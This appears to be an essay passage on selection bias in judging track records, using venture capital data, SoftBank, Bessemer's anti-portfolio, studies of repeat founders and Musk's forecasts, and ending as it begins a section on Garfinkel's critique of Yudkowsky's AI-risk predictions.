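Returns in real venture portfolios are also lopsided. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) gives figures from Horsley Bridge, a firm that has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments, which took 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. Among deals that returned more than ten times the stake, the average return was around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great funds. The great funds also lost money on a larger share of their deals than the good funds did. Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares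 the great funds to Babe Ruth, who struck out a lot but was still one of baseball's greatest hitters.

The comparison is a fair description, but Dixon sorted the funds by how well they did. The bad funds also lost money often, and some may have taken the same kind of risks as the great ones and failed. Frequent losses are therefore not evidence that an investor is great, even though great investors can have them.

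### Masayoshi Son's two reputations

Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese group SoftBank, looks brilliant or reckless depending on the deal. In 2000 SoftBank put $20 million into Alibaba, then a small Chinese internet company. According to the online encyclopedia doc.surf, that investment was worth $60 billion when Alibaba went public in 2014, about 3,000 times what SoftBank had put in.

The case against Son rests on his investment in WeWork, an office-sharing company. He overrode his lieutenants' objections and gave its founder billions of dollars (Lee, 2023). The company's valuation reached $47 billion in early 2019. By that November, SoftBank had written off $9.2 billion of the $10.3 billion it had invested (Fortune, 2019), and Son told investors, "There was a problem with my own judgment." When WeWork went bankrupt in 2023, Business Insider (2023) put SoftBank's cumulative loss at $14.4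 billion.

Alibaba's gain would cover the WeWork loss four times over, but that sum still uses only two deals. SoftBank publishes totals for its venture funds, which Son launched in 2017 with the first Vision Fund. SoftBank's *Investor Briefing* (2026) gives these figures for 30 June 2026:

| | Invested | Total value | Value per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Fund 1 | $87.8 billion | $116.9 billion | $1.33 |
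| Vision Fund 2 | $110.7 billion | $131.3 billion | $1.19 |
| Latin America funds | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $0.87 |
| All funds | $206.1 billion | $254.6 billion | $1.24 |

Total value, before fees and taxes, includes money the funds have already made from sales and the estimated value of what they still hold. A total of $1.24 per dollar invested is a modest gain. Whether it is good depends on how long SoftBank had the money invested, since a dollar growing at 5% a year would reach $1.28 in five years. The $14.4 billion lost on WeWork was a large mistake, but it does not determine the total. It equals about 7% of everything the funds invested, and part of the loss fell on SoftBank itself.

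The total does depend on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. By the end of March 2026, SoftBank had put $191.6 billion into the funds' investments, which had a total value of $236.9 billion, a gain of $45.3 billion. Quartz (2026) reports that Vision Fund 2 had recorded $42.1 billion of gains on OpenAI in the preceding twelve months. Without them, the funds would have gained about $3 billion on all their investments since 2017. A year earlier, Vision Fund 2 was about $23 billion below cost, and the funds together had roughly broken even. A critic in March 2025 and an admirer in March 2026 could have reached opposite verdicts from the complete figures because one company's valuation had changed.

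SoftBank has since invested more in OpenAI. 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts its total investment at $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%. The whole group lost 1.1 trillion yen, or about $7 billion, in the quarter that ended in September, according to Kageyama's *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (2026). Most of the funds' profit is an estimate until SoftBank can sell its OpenAI shares.

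The choice of period matters as much as the choice of deals. In a letter to shareholders, Son credits SoftBank with an internal rate of return of 43% a year from 1994 to 2021, through investments in companies like Yahoo, Alibaba and the game maker Supercell. He adds that the Vision Funds fell short. An internal rate of return is the yearly growth rate at which an investor's payments in and out would balance. The 43% is impressive over 27 years, but an early success can keep this rate high almost regardless of later losses.

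Suppose someone invests $1 million and gets back $100 million five years later. Five years after that, the investor puts the $100 million into a second venture, which returns only $50 million after another five years. The investor has paid in $101 million and received $150 million, about 1.5 times the money. But the internal rate of return is still about 151% a year, almost exactly what it would have been without the second investment.

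Both of Son's reputations also leave out deals that people no longer argue about. In 1999, according to doc.surf, SoftBank sold a computer-memory company back to its original owners for about a third of what it had paid. His execution record should include that sale and the rest of his early investments.

### The companies Bessemer turned down

Investors can also become known for deals they missed. Bessemer Venture Partners, one of the oldest American venture firms, jokes about its misses in what it calls its anti-portfolio. On its website, Bessemer's *Continuous innovation across every era of technology* names Apple, Atlassian, eBay, Facebook, FedEx, Google and Tesla. One partner called Apple "outrageously expensive" when the company was valued at $60 million. A friend wanted to introduce another partner to the two students building Google in her garage, and he asked how to leave the house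 without going near the garage. The firm turned down FedEx seven times.

According to an older introduction to Bessemer Venture Partners' *The Anti-Portfolio*, a company is listed only if Bessemer had the chance to invest and declined, and the company later became a tremendous success. The list is therefore openly selected by outcome. It omits companies that Bessemer turned down and that then failed, although a venture firm turns down far more companies than it backs. It also omits the companies Bessemer did invest in. According to the same web page, more than 155 of those have gone public and more than 450 are still active.

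A long list of misses is almost no evidence of how skilled a firm is. Suppose a firm hears from 20,000 start-ups over the years, 20 of which will become giants, and has the money to back 200. A firm that chooses at random will back an average of 0.2 giants and miss 19.8. A firm that is ten times better at spotting them will back an average of two and miss 18. The better firm will probably be far richer, but its list of misses will be only slightly shorter.

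The reasons on the list look foolish now because readers know how the companies turned out. Bessemer's partners were wrong to reject Apple as "too expensive", but many other start-ups that looked too expensive must have been overpriced. To judge whether the partners were generally wrong to reject companies on price, we would need to know every company they rejected for that reason and what happened to each.

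Bessemer also tells the stories of seven successful investments on the same page, again chosen by outcome. In one, a partner twice declined to back Toast, which makes payment systems for restaurants, before changing his mind. If he had declined a third time, Toast would presumably be on the list of missed deals.

Bessemer's list of companies it turned down has changed with the companies' fortunes. Techdirt's *Bessemer's Anti-Portfolio* (August 2000) reported that the list included the chip maker Intel and Exodus, a web-hosting company. Neither is among today's seven. Exodus went bankrupt in 2001, so turning it down was no longer a mistake. The list does suggest that Bessemer had the chance to invest in some of the best companies of its time. Such access may matter more in venture investing than judgment does.

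### One hundred thousand venture capitalists

Measuring how often venture capitalists succeed requires counting the unknown ones too. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, collected the names of just over 100,000 people who worked at American venture firms between 1996 and 2025, about 37,000 of them in investment jobs. They relied heavily on archived copies of the firms' websites, which list who worked there in a given year, whether or not they later succeeded. Of the investment staff, 16,425 were named on at least one investment.

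Jackson and Strebulaev counted an investment as a success if the company went public, reached a valuation of at least $1 billion, or sold for at least five times the capital it had raised. Only 38% of the 16,425 investors had at least one success, about 15% had three or more, and 6% had six or more. Profits were even more concentrated. The top 1%, about 120 people, made about 57% of the roughly $1.2 trillion in net profits, and the top 5% made about 90%.

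The other 62% may still be able to pick companies. About 14% of investments in the data succeeded. At that rate, an investor would have no successes about 73% of the time after two investments and about 29% of the time after eight. About a third of the investments date from 2020 or later, so some of those companies may yet succeed.

Concentrated profits don't prove that the people at the top are skilled, either. Suppose every venture capitalist makes eight equal investments at the odds in the 50-company example. About 15% of them will land at least one hundredfold deal. They will make all of the industry's net profit, and the other 85% will lose money on average, even though everyone had the same chances. Real profits are more concentrated, with 5% of people making 90% of the profit. Skill could explain the difference, but so could rarer and larger winners, or a few people making many more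 and bigger investments.

Repeated success by the same people would be better evidence of skill. Jackson and Strebulaev compared investments made in the same year, industry and state by investors with different track records. An investment was 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed if the investor already had one success, and 6.7 points more likely if the investor had five or more. The larger increase is nearly half the average success rate of 14%. But even an investor with five successes should expect roughly four out of five new investments to fall short.

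### Early success and better deals

Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, studied why success persists among venture firms rather than individuals. They checked whether companies that American venture firms invested in between 1961 and 2008 had gone public or been acquired by 2016. About 20% of the investments led to a public listing.

For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher on average, an 8% increase on the base rate of 20%. So if five of a firm's first ten companies went public, when two would be normal, its later rate should be about 25%, much closer to the base rate than to its early 50%. This is why shrinkage, which means moving an estimate based on a short record towards the base rate, matters so much for investors.

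About half of the effect disappeared when Nanda and colleagues compared firms investing in the same industry, state, year and stage of company development. The rest faded as firms made more investments, and after about the 60th company a firm's early success predicted little or nothing. The average fund in the data held about 18 companies, so the advantage lasted into a firm's third or fourth fund. Some of the fading came from unsuccessful firms closing, but most came from surviving firms growing more alike.

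Nanda and colleagues then tested whether early success reflected good judgment. They replaced each firm's early results with the average results of other firms that had invested in the same kinds of companies at the same time. These averages can't reflect how well the firm chose individual companies or how much it helped them, yet they predicted its later success as well as its own early results did. This suggests that the early winners had mostly been in the right place at the right time.

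When venture firms with early successes moved into industries and regions that were new to them, they chose no better than other firms. This suggests that their early success did not come from a skill at spotting promising industries or regions early.

The early winners began to join larger groups of investors and put more of their money into later rounds, when it is easier to tell whether a start-up is working. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining advantage. Nanda and colleagues think that early success, even when lucky, gives a firm a reputation that brings it better deals. Founders of promising start-ups can often choose their investors, and they sometimes accept a lower price from a prestigious one. By contrast, anyone can buy a public company's shares at the market price, which may be why persistence is almost absent among mutual funds.

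The imaginary manager Robin benefited from an early hit in the same way. Backers who choose investors for their fame may therefore do well, even if that fame began with luck.

One weakness of the study is that its measure of success counts a company that listed at a modest price the same as Google, although the rare giants make most of the money. A firm that was unusually good at finding giants could therefore look ordinary. The results are also better evidence about firms than about the people in them, who can change firms.

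### The case for skill

Other research gives stronger evidence that investors differ in ability. According to Jackson and Strebulaev, Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf found in 2015 that the individual investor on a start-up's board explained 12% of the variation in whether the company later went public, far more than the investor's firm or the year did. If outcomes depended only on luck and the firm's reputation, it shouldn't matter so much which partner took the seat.

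Performance also persists across whole funds. In the same summary, Harris and three colleagues (2023) report that firms with a fund in the top quarter of returns tend to stay there, and that they beat firms in the bottom quarter by more than 30 percentage points a year. Nanda and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kaplan and Schoar in which the correlation between a venture firm's return on one fund and its next was nearly 0.7, about as high as the year-to-year correlation for superforecasters. A fund's return combines many investments, so it is less noisy than the outcome of any single company. It also reflects how much more money a firm put into its winners and how quickly it gave up on its losers, which Nanda and colleagues left out.

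These findings show that results persist, but persistence could come from better access to deals as well as from skill. Founders may prefer a famous partner just as they prefer a famous firm, and Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf didn't separate partners' judgment from the quality of the start-ups they were offered. Jackson and Strebulaev also interpret their results as evidence of skill, but concede that they can't distinguish choosing good companies from helping them afterwards.

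Jackson and Strebulaev found a way to estimate how much fame helps an investor. Forbes magazine has published the Midas List, a ranking of the top 100 venture investors, almost every year since 2001. An investor who narrowly makes the list should be about as good as one who narrowly misses it, so a later difference between them would suggest that the publicity helped. Forbes doesn't publish its full method or say who came 101st, so Jackson and Strebulaev built their own ranking from each investor's deals. Their top 100 included about 60% of the American venture capitalists on the Forbes list.

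They first compared people who made the list unexpectedly with people their ranking had placed on it but Forbes left out. In the years after publication, those on the list were 5.5 percentage points more likely in a given year to invest in a company that later succeeded, about 10% above the average. They then compared the last five or ten names on the list with the five or ten who, by their estimate, had just missed it. The difference in later success was 0.1 points for the groups of five and 7.2 points for the groups of ten, and neither was statistically significant.

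However, the investors who narrowly made the list were more likely to back a company that later reached a valuation of $5 billion, by 14.3 percentage points in the group of five and 9.4 in the group of ten. Their existing investments did no better than before, so Jackson and Strebulaev conclude that the list gave investors access to better start-ups, since it is unlikely to have made them more skilled.

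That is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it sounds. Nobody outside Forbes knows who ranked 101st. Forbes also asks investors and their firms about their deals, so its editors may have had favorable information about the unexpected names that the researchers lacked. In that case, some of the later success would have happened without the list. However, the two groups had followed similar paths in the years before publication.

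How much the difference between skill and access matters depends on the reader's purpose. A pension fund choosing where to invest can be content with access, because access also makes money as long as it lasts and the venture fund's managers don't take the extra profit in fees. Jackson and Strebulaev found that investors with certain backgrounds, such as a degree from a top university, had more successful companies in their funds, but the funds' returns after fees were no higher. One possible reason is that successful investors charge more. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether a famous investor is right about the next important technology, because being offered shares in the best start-ups of the last decade doesn't show an ability to predict the next decade's.

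### Returns that nobody sees

Valuing a whole portfolio requires knowing what each company is worth, but private companies usually have no current price. A company gets a new price when it raises money, goes public or finds a buyer, and companies that are doing well do these things more often. A company in trouble may go years without a new price.

Suppose a fund invests $1 million in each of ten companies. A year later, three of its stakes are worth $3 million each and seven are worth $400,000 each, for a total of $11.8 million, or 1.18 times their cost. Only the three strong companies raise new money. If the fund still values the other seven stakes at cost, it will report $16 million, or 1.6 times. A researcher who averages only the investments with new prices will conclude that venture capital triples investors' money.

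The economist John Cochrane corrected for this problem in *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2005), which lowered his estimate of the average return from 698% to 59%. The finance researchers Arthur Korteweg and Morten Sørensen have since made similar corrections.

Even a recent valuation can be too high. A start-up's headline valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, but the newest shares often carry special rights that make them worth more than the rest. Strebulaev and a colleague had earlier found that private companies valued at over $1 billion were overvalued by 48% on average. Jackson and Strebulaev therefore multiply the latest valuation of any company that is still private by 0.68 (1/1.48).

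This can matter a lot for SoftBank's OpenAI stake, which had cost $34.6 billion and had a stated value of $79.6 billion at the end of March 2026. Cutting that value by 32% would remove about $25 billion, more than half of the Vision Funds' total gain at the time. OpenAI may not be an average case, and SoftBank's accountants may already allow for some of the difference. Even so, the funds' total gain depends heavily on the value assigned to this one unsold stake.

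The databases can also miss failures. Nanda and colleagues note that theirs under-reports them and lists many failed companies as still operating. This doesn't affect hit rates like theirs, which divide successes by all investments, but dividing by successes plus known failures gives a rate that is too high.

Whole funds may also be missing if managers with poor results prefer not to report them. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson checked for this in *VC Fund Performance*, a post on his blog, AVC. He compared a database of voluntarily reported results with one from Cambridge Associates, an adviser that collects results from every fund its clients invest in. For funds raised between 1981 and 1997, the two databases showed similar returns in most years, and Wilson concluded that selective reporting was not a big problem.

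One of his readers pointed out that the second database might be selected too, since an adviser should steer its clients towards better funds. If both sources leave out the weak funds, they will agree and both be wrong. Another reader noted that the voluntary database held only 54 funds for 2001 and 19 for 2002. According to Nanda and colleagues, Kaplan and Schoar found that whether funds reported their returns had little to do with performance, so the problem may be limited.

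Jackson and Strebulaev's archived websites avoid some of these problems, because a page saved in 2005 lists that year's staff and investments before anyone knew the results. The researchers couldn't recover usable pages for 22% of the firms they sought, and those firms were more likely to have closed. Commercial databases filled about half the gap. The firms still missing had raised only about 4% of the industry's money.

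## Founders: famous companies and the odds for the next one

Most founders start only one or two companies, so their records are much shorter than an investor's. When a well-known founder announces a new company, people usually have only one earlier result to judge by. That result helps somewhat in predicting how the new company will do, but less than people might expect from the founder's reputation.

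### The second company

In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner and colleagues used a commercial database of companies that had raised venture capital. The database names the founders, so they could see who had started another company. They studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies funded through 2000. A company counted as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by December 2007. They estimated the chance of success for three groups, adjusting for industry, year, location and the company's age and stage.

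| Founder's history | Each founder counted | Each company counted once | Companies backed by the same venture firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% | 30.7% | 28.9% |
| Failed before | 21.8% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| First company | 20.9% | 17.1% | 17.5% |

People often quote these results as 30%, 20% and 18%, which are the figures from an earlier draft, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008). Lerner, a co-author, repeats them in a summary, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*. The published paper gives 30%, 22% and 21%, so previously successful founders lead first-time founders by 9 percentage points rather than 12.

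That lead matters a great deal to a venture fund. If it backs 100 past winners instead of 100 newcomers, it should expect about 30 successes instead of 21. But any one famous founder's next company still has about a 70% chance of failing. Failure here includes companies that never went public but were sold at a good price, though the results were similar when Gompers and colleagues also counted sales for more than $50 million as successes.

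The 30% is also a rough estimate. Only about 260 founders in the data had succeeded the first time and then started another company, so their true lead over founders who had failed could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points. The companies date from a period that ended with the internet boom, when going public was unusually easy.

Founders who had failed before succeeded 22% of the time, almost the same as the 21% for newcomers. If success depends on fixed ability, their rate should have been lower, at about 19%. Suppose 100 newcomers all tried again with the same abilities. They should produce 21 successes again. The 21 who succeeded the first time, at a 30% success rate, would account for about six of those, leaving 15 for the 79 who had failed, or 19%.

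Gompers and colleagues think it more likely that investors refuse to fund the weakest founders a second time than that founders learned from failing. Their figures imply that about 12% of the founders who succeeded the first time came back with another venture-backed company, against 7% of those who failed. So the 22% covers only people who had failed and could still persuade an investor. They also suspect that the very best founders stay away because they are too rich or too busy to start again. If so, the figures understate how much past success matters.

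### Skill, timing and easier access

*Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, an early version of the study, attributed a large part of success to skill. The published paper is more cautious and adds that founders, like venture firms, can benefit from a reputation for skill even if they were only lucky, because engineers, customers and suppliers are more willing to commit to a founder who has succeeded before.

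Gompers and colleagues tried to separate a founder's timing from how well the founder ran the company. Timing matters a lot, since 52% of the computer companies founded in 1983 eventually went public but only 18% of those founded in 1985 did. The researchers measured timing by how other companies in the same industry and year had done, and management by how far a founder's own result differed from that. Both helped to predict the next company's success. Founders at the 75th percentile for timing with their first company had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with their second, compared with 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. For management, the figures were 30.5% and 23.4%.

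Gompers and colleagues argue that timing a company well is a skill, because founders who timed their first company well also tended to time the second one well, but the evidence for this is thin. If the timing of a founder's first company had raised its expected success rate by ten points, the founder's second company was in an industry and year with a success rate about 1.7 points higher. After adjusting for both the industry and the year of the second company, the difference was only about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Gompers and colleagues conclude that the good timing clustered in particular booms, mainly in internet companies and biotechnology. Adjusting for the year arguably removes part of the skill they want to measure, which is picking a good year. But founders who stayed in an industry through its boom would produce the same pattern without that skill, and about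 six in ten second companies were in the same industry as the first. Nanda and colleagues found that venture firms with early successes chose no better than others when they moved into new fields.

The evidence on access is also ambiguous. First-time founders had a 20.9% chance of success with an experienced venture firm and 14.3% with an inexperienced one. For founders who had succeeded before, the choice of firm made almost no difference (32.2% against 31.6%). These founders may have been skilled enough not to need a firm's help, or their reputations may have attracted good staff and customers without it.

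Gompers and colleagues found that investors paid no premium for the companies of founders who had succeeded before, which suggests they did not value track records highly. Repeat founders did raise money earlier in a company's life, though, and they now seem to have a clearer advantage. EU-Startups' *Serial founders are in demand* (2023) cites figures from PitchBook, a data company, showing that repeat founders raise about 2.5 times as much as first-time founders in the earliest rounds and 3.4 times as much later. These figures cover all repeat founders, including those whose earlier companies failed.

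How much a track record helps also depends on the founder's gender. *Financing the Next VC-Backed Startup* (Hebert, Yimfor and Tookes, 2025) found that investors rewarded men for having founded a company before, whether it had succeeded or failed. Women raised less after a failure and no more after a success. If money helps a company succeed, some of the difference between founders' later results comes from how investors reacted to their earlier ones.

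Three economists tried to measure luck directly in two studies and reached opposite answers. Loderer, Peyer and Liechti surveyed Swiss entrepreneurs for *What matters more for entrepreneurial success* (2009) and found luck two to three times as important as skills or personality. They also found no relation between experience and performance, which they said contradicted Gompers and colleagues. In *Luck and Entrepreneurial Success* (2014), they ranked luck last among the factors they studied. It accounted for less than a third of the variation in performance, and experience was especially important.

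The later paper defines luck as unexpected performance, roughly the part of the results that a statistical model couldn't explain. By that definition, a talent that nobody measured can count as luck. The paper finds that luck matters in choosing the right moment to enter a market, which Gompers and colleagues call a skill. The split between luck and skill therefore depends heavily on how they are defined, and the survey evidence doesn't settle it.

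### Later studies of repeat founders

*The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs* (Shaw and Sørensen, 2019) compared firms in Denmark from 2001 to 2013. Founders who opened more than one business had 98% higher sales and were 49% more productive than those who opened only one. *When Starting Companies, Experience Matters* (Walsh, 2019), an article for Stanford's business school, puts the number of firms at roughly 215,000 and adds that a repeat founder's second firm had 55% higher sales than the first. Shaw told Walsh that luck can't explain the results because it is not repeatable.

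That argument is too quick, because the study groups founders by whether they later started another firm. People whose first business does well have more reason, and more money, to open another. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people each open a shop, and half of the shops do well by luck. If 30% of the lucky owners and 10% of the others open a second shop, 75% of the 200 repeat founders will have had a good first shop, compared with 44% of the 800 one-time founders. The venture data have the same problem. Of the founders who later started another company, 36.7% had succeeded with their first, compared with 24.3% of those who never started another.

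Second firms are a fairer test, and luck alone would not make them better than the first. But Shaw and Sørensen also found that repeat founders started with more capital and labour, and 84% of them were still running a successful first business after they opened the second. Resources from the first firm could explain some of what looks like learning. Walsh opens with Elon Musk, but most of the firms in the study were small, and the average repeat founder's firm sold about $54,800 a month.

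A founder's later companies don't always do better than the first. *Startups and Stanford University* (2017) covers 1,071 founders with links to Stanford who had started more than one company. Their first companies raised $28 million on average, and the average rose with each new venture, to $58 million for the fourth. Among companies that were sold, the average price fell from $739 million for first ventures to $232 million for fourth ones. Prices for companies that went public show no such decline. A few huge sales can dominate an average, so the decline is weak evidence that repeat founders get worse. But the figures suggest that investors' confidence can grow faster than results.

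The odds are very different under a stricter definition of success. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) published 9,000 anonymous profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. A founder counted as successful only if the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. Ihlamur (2026) analysed half of the profiles in *When Career Data Runs Out*. Among founders who had already sold one company or taken one public, 22.8% succeeded, against 8.5% of founders with no such exit. The figure for founders with two exits was 60%, but the counts in the paper imply that this was three people out of five, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

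These percentages overstate the real chances because 9% of the profiles belong to successful founders, while Chen and colleagues put the actual rate at 1.9%. If the sample is otherwise typical, correcting for this gives a founder with an earlier exit about a 6% chance and a founder without one about 1.8%. An earlier exit roughly triples the chance, but about 94 out of 100 founders who have one will still fall short. About 90% of the successful founders in Ihlamur's data had no earlier exit, so an investor who backed only founders with one would have missed them. (Ihlamur gives 84%, which comes from a smaller group of 81.)

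### Young founders and college dropouts

Famous founders also distort beliefs about which kinds of people succeed. Bill Gates was 19 when he started Microsoft, Steve Jobs was 21 when he started Apple, and Mark Zuckerberg was 19 when he launched Facebook. *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses these three to explain why people think of successful founders as young.

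In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) checked this belief against American administrative records on 2.7 million founders whose companies went on to hire at least one employee. The founders' average age was 42. Among founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies, it was 45. The pattern was similar in high-technology industries.

Successful founders might be middle-aged simply because most founders are, so their average age has to be compared with that of all founders. Suppose the ages of all founders follow a bell curve centred on 42 and those of the founders of the fastest-growing companies follow one centred on 45, both with a standard deviation of 11 years. A 50-year-old founder would then be about 1.6 times as likely as a 30-year-old to start one of the fastest-growing companies.

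The records can't show whether founders benefit from age itself or from things they gain with age, such as savings and contacts. They are also a poor guide to the very largest companies. The top one in 1,000 includes far more companies than the few famous giants, so young founders could be unusually common among the giants without much effect on the average founder age.

The evidence about college dropouts is weaker, even though critics often treat the question as settled. Scientific American's *The Perils of “Survivorship Bias”* points out that many more dropouts have failed as founders than have succeeded. This is surely true, but more graduates have failed as founders than have succeeded, too. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of the successful college dropout* (2017) reports that the vast majority of America's success stories are graduates, and names Jeff Bezos, Sheryl Sandberg and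 Marissa Mayer. Sandberg and Mayer made their names as executives, not founders. More importantly, the share of successful people who are graduates doesn't show how likely a graduate is to succeed.

To tell whether dropouts are more likely than other founders to build a billion-dollar company, we need to know the share of dropouts among all founders. Suppose 10% of the founders of billion-dollar companies dropped out. If 5% of all founders did, dropouts are twice as likely as the average founder to build such a company. If 20% of all founders did, they are half as likely. Lists of famous dropouts and famous graduates don't show which case is true.

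People draw firm conclusions from such lists anyway. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues showed some online participants five successful companies paired with founders who had graduated. Others saw the same five companies paired with founders who had dropped out, which was possible because many such companies have one founder of each kind. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek did not. Participants then bet on whether a graduate or a dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company.

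Participants had to acknowledge that the examples were one-sided and that the new founders would come from a representative database. They earned 50 cents for taking part and another dollar for a correct bet. Those who had seen dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates. Most were at least moderately confident, and many wrote explanations of why dropping out or graduating helps, although the examples had given no reasons. As in Enke's experiment, knowing about the selection was not enough to make people correct for it.

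### The companies an investor turned down

Stories about famous founders leave out the failures, and so do most data on investors' choices, because databases usually start with the companies that got money. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses a rare full list of the deals one investor considered. The investor, a small Chicago firm specialising in very young companies in the American Midwest, looked at 8,815 deals between August 2015 and December 2021. It analysed 366 of them closely, scoring each on its team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round, and invested in 114.

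Jang and Kaplan looked up what had happened to the companies by March 2024. Even among those the investor never scored, about 30% had raised at least $1 million in venture capital. The comparison is fairer without companies outside the Midwest, because the firm mostly rejected those for their location.

| Midwestern companies | Never scored | Scored but turned down | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
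| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Neither survived nor found a buyer | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The last column is useful only in comparison with the other two. If 32% of the companies the investor ignored had also raised $10 million, its choices would have been no better than chance, but only 7% did, so it evidently could tell better companies from worse ones. The middle column helps to separate the investor's skill at choosing companies from the help it gave them. The companies it scored and turned down got no money from it, yet they did better than the ones it never scored, so its help can't explain that difference. Close scrutiny by an investor may improve a company, though, and Jang and Kaplan cite British evidence that it does.

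A list of this investor's missed deals would be as misleading as Bessemer's. The investor turned down about 5,000 Midwestern companies without scoring them, and about 350 of those raised at least $10 million. So did about 37 others that it scored and then turned down. Only about 36 of its own investments raised that much, so its misses outnumber its hits by more than ten to one.

The team score covered the founders' skills, passion and experience, including earlier companies. It predicted whether a company would raise $1 million. But after adjustment for industry, date and the source of the deal, it did not predict whether the company would raise $10 million or more, or whether it would survive. The product score did predict raising $10 million or more. Companies with high scores for both product and market were more than 28 percentage points more likely to raise that much.

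Jang and Kaplan think this fits earlier research suggesting that venture capitalists put too much weight on the team. An attractive founder may be good at winning over the first investors, while later funding depends more on whether the product sells. That would also explain how famous founders can raise large sums for companies that then disappoint.

The finding has limits. Only about 27 of the scored companies raised $25 million, so the study could easily have missed a real but modest effect of the team. High team scores did help when combined with high scores for product or market. Money raised is also an imperfect measure of success, since one company in the portfolio raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times what the investor had paid. The results also come from one firm that did well enough to raise four funds. In a study that Jang and Kaplan cite, another successful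 venture firm's scores had no relation to how its investments turned out.

### Elon Musk's promises and companies

Musk has been exceptionally successful as a founder, but some of his forecasts have been famously wrong. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. Tesla gave its first robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee on board.

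Musk's companies have done better than his predictions. Compaq bought his first one in 1999, and Musk received $22 million, according to Walsh. He then co-founded X.com, which merged with PayPal and brought him another $165 million when the merged company was sold in 2002. He went on to start SpaceX and lead Tesla, which he had joined as an early investor. Tesla became the world's most valuable carmaker in 2020, the year for which he had promised a million robotaxis.

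A founder can miss every deadline and still build good companies. Suppose a founder promises each of ten products within a year and delivers all of them three years late. Every promised date was wrong, but a company can survive a long delay if customers keep buying what it already sells and investors keep funding it. A founder who says at the start of each of ten projects that it will probably fail, and then sees each one fail, forecasts well but builds nothing.

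The relevant record depends on the decision. Someone who bought a Tesla in 2016 mainly because they expected it to drive itself soon needed to know how often Musk had met the dates he promised. His success with rockets was not a reason to believe a date for driverless cars. Someone considering a job at his next company would learn more from how his earlier companies had done, and the missed dates are not a reason to expect the new one to fail.

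Like Ballmer's remark about the iPhone, the two driverless-car promises are famous because they failed, so they don't show how often Musk meets a deadline.

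## A dispute over selected examples: Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky with a list of his famous failed forecasts and admitted, as such critics seldom do, that he had left out the successful ones. The people who replied argued at length about what such a list can prove.

Yudkowsky helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In April 2022 he published an essay about "dying with dignity", which put humanity's chance of surviving AI close to zero. Garfinkel (2022) replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that readers shouldn't rely too heavily on that estimate. He posted the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good.

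### Garfinkel's argument

Garfinkel thinks readers who can't assess the technical arguments themselves are right to give some weight to people who know more. Yudkowsky is an obvious choice, since he has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else, and he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to make it known. But Garfinkel argues that several of Yudkowsky's past forecasts about technology were dramatic and overconfident, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have learned from them. Garfinkel concludes that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than the estimates of other smart people who have thought about it for a long time.

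Garfinkel still recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he notes that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is a few per cent, which he calls extremely high. He worries that newcomers will adopt a probability near 100% because Yudkowsky stated it, and then neglect other dangers or live in needless fear.

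He gives these examples:

| What Yudkowsky expected or argued | When | How it has turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction | 1999 | It did not arrive |
| His own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | The team never built it |
| A small team with little computing power could create an AI that rewrites itself and soon takes over the world | 2008 | Disputed |
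| The arguments about AI already justified a probability of catastrophe of around 50% | Early 2010s | Disputed |
| Mathematical results about consistent choices support the fear of AI | 2016 | Disputed |

Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He gives a 50% chance that he will later want to correct something in the post. In a footnote, he grants that cherry-picking is normally bad, even when the writer admits it, but he hopes it is fair against someone who is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successful predictions.

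### How strong the examples are

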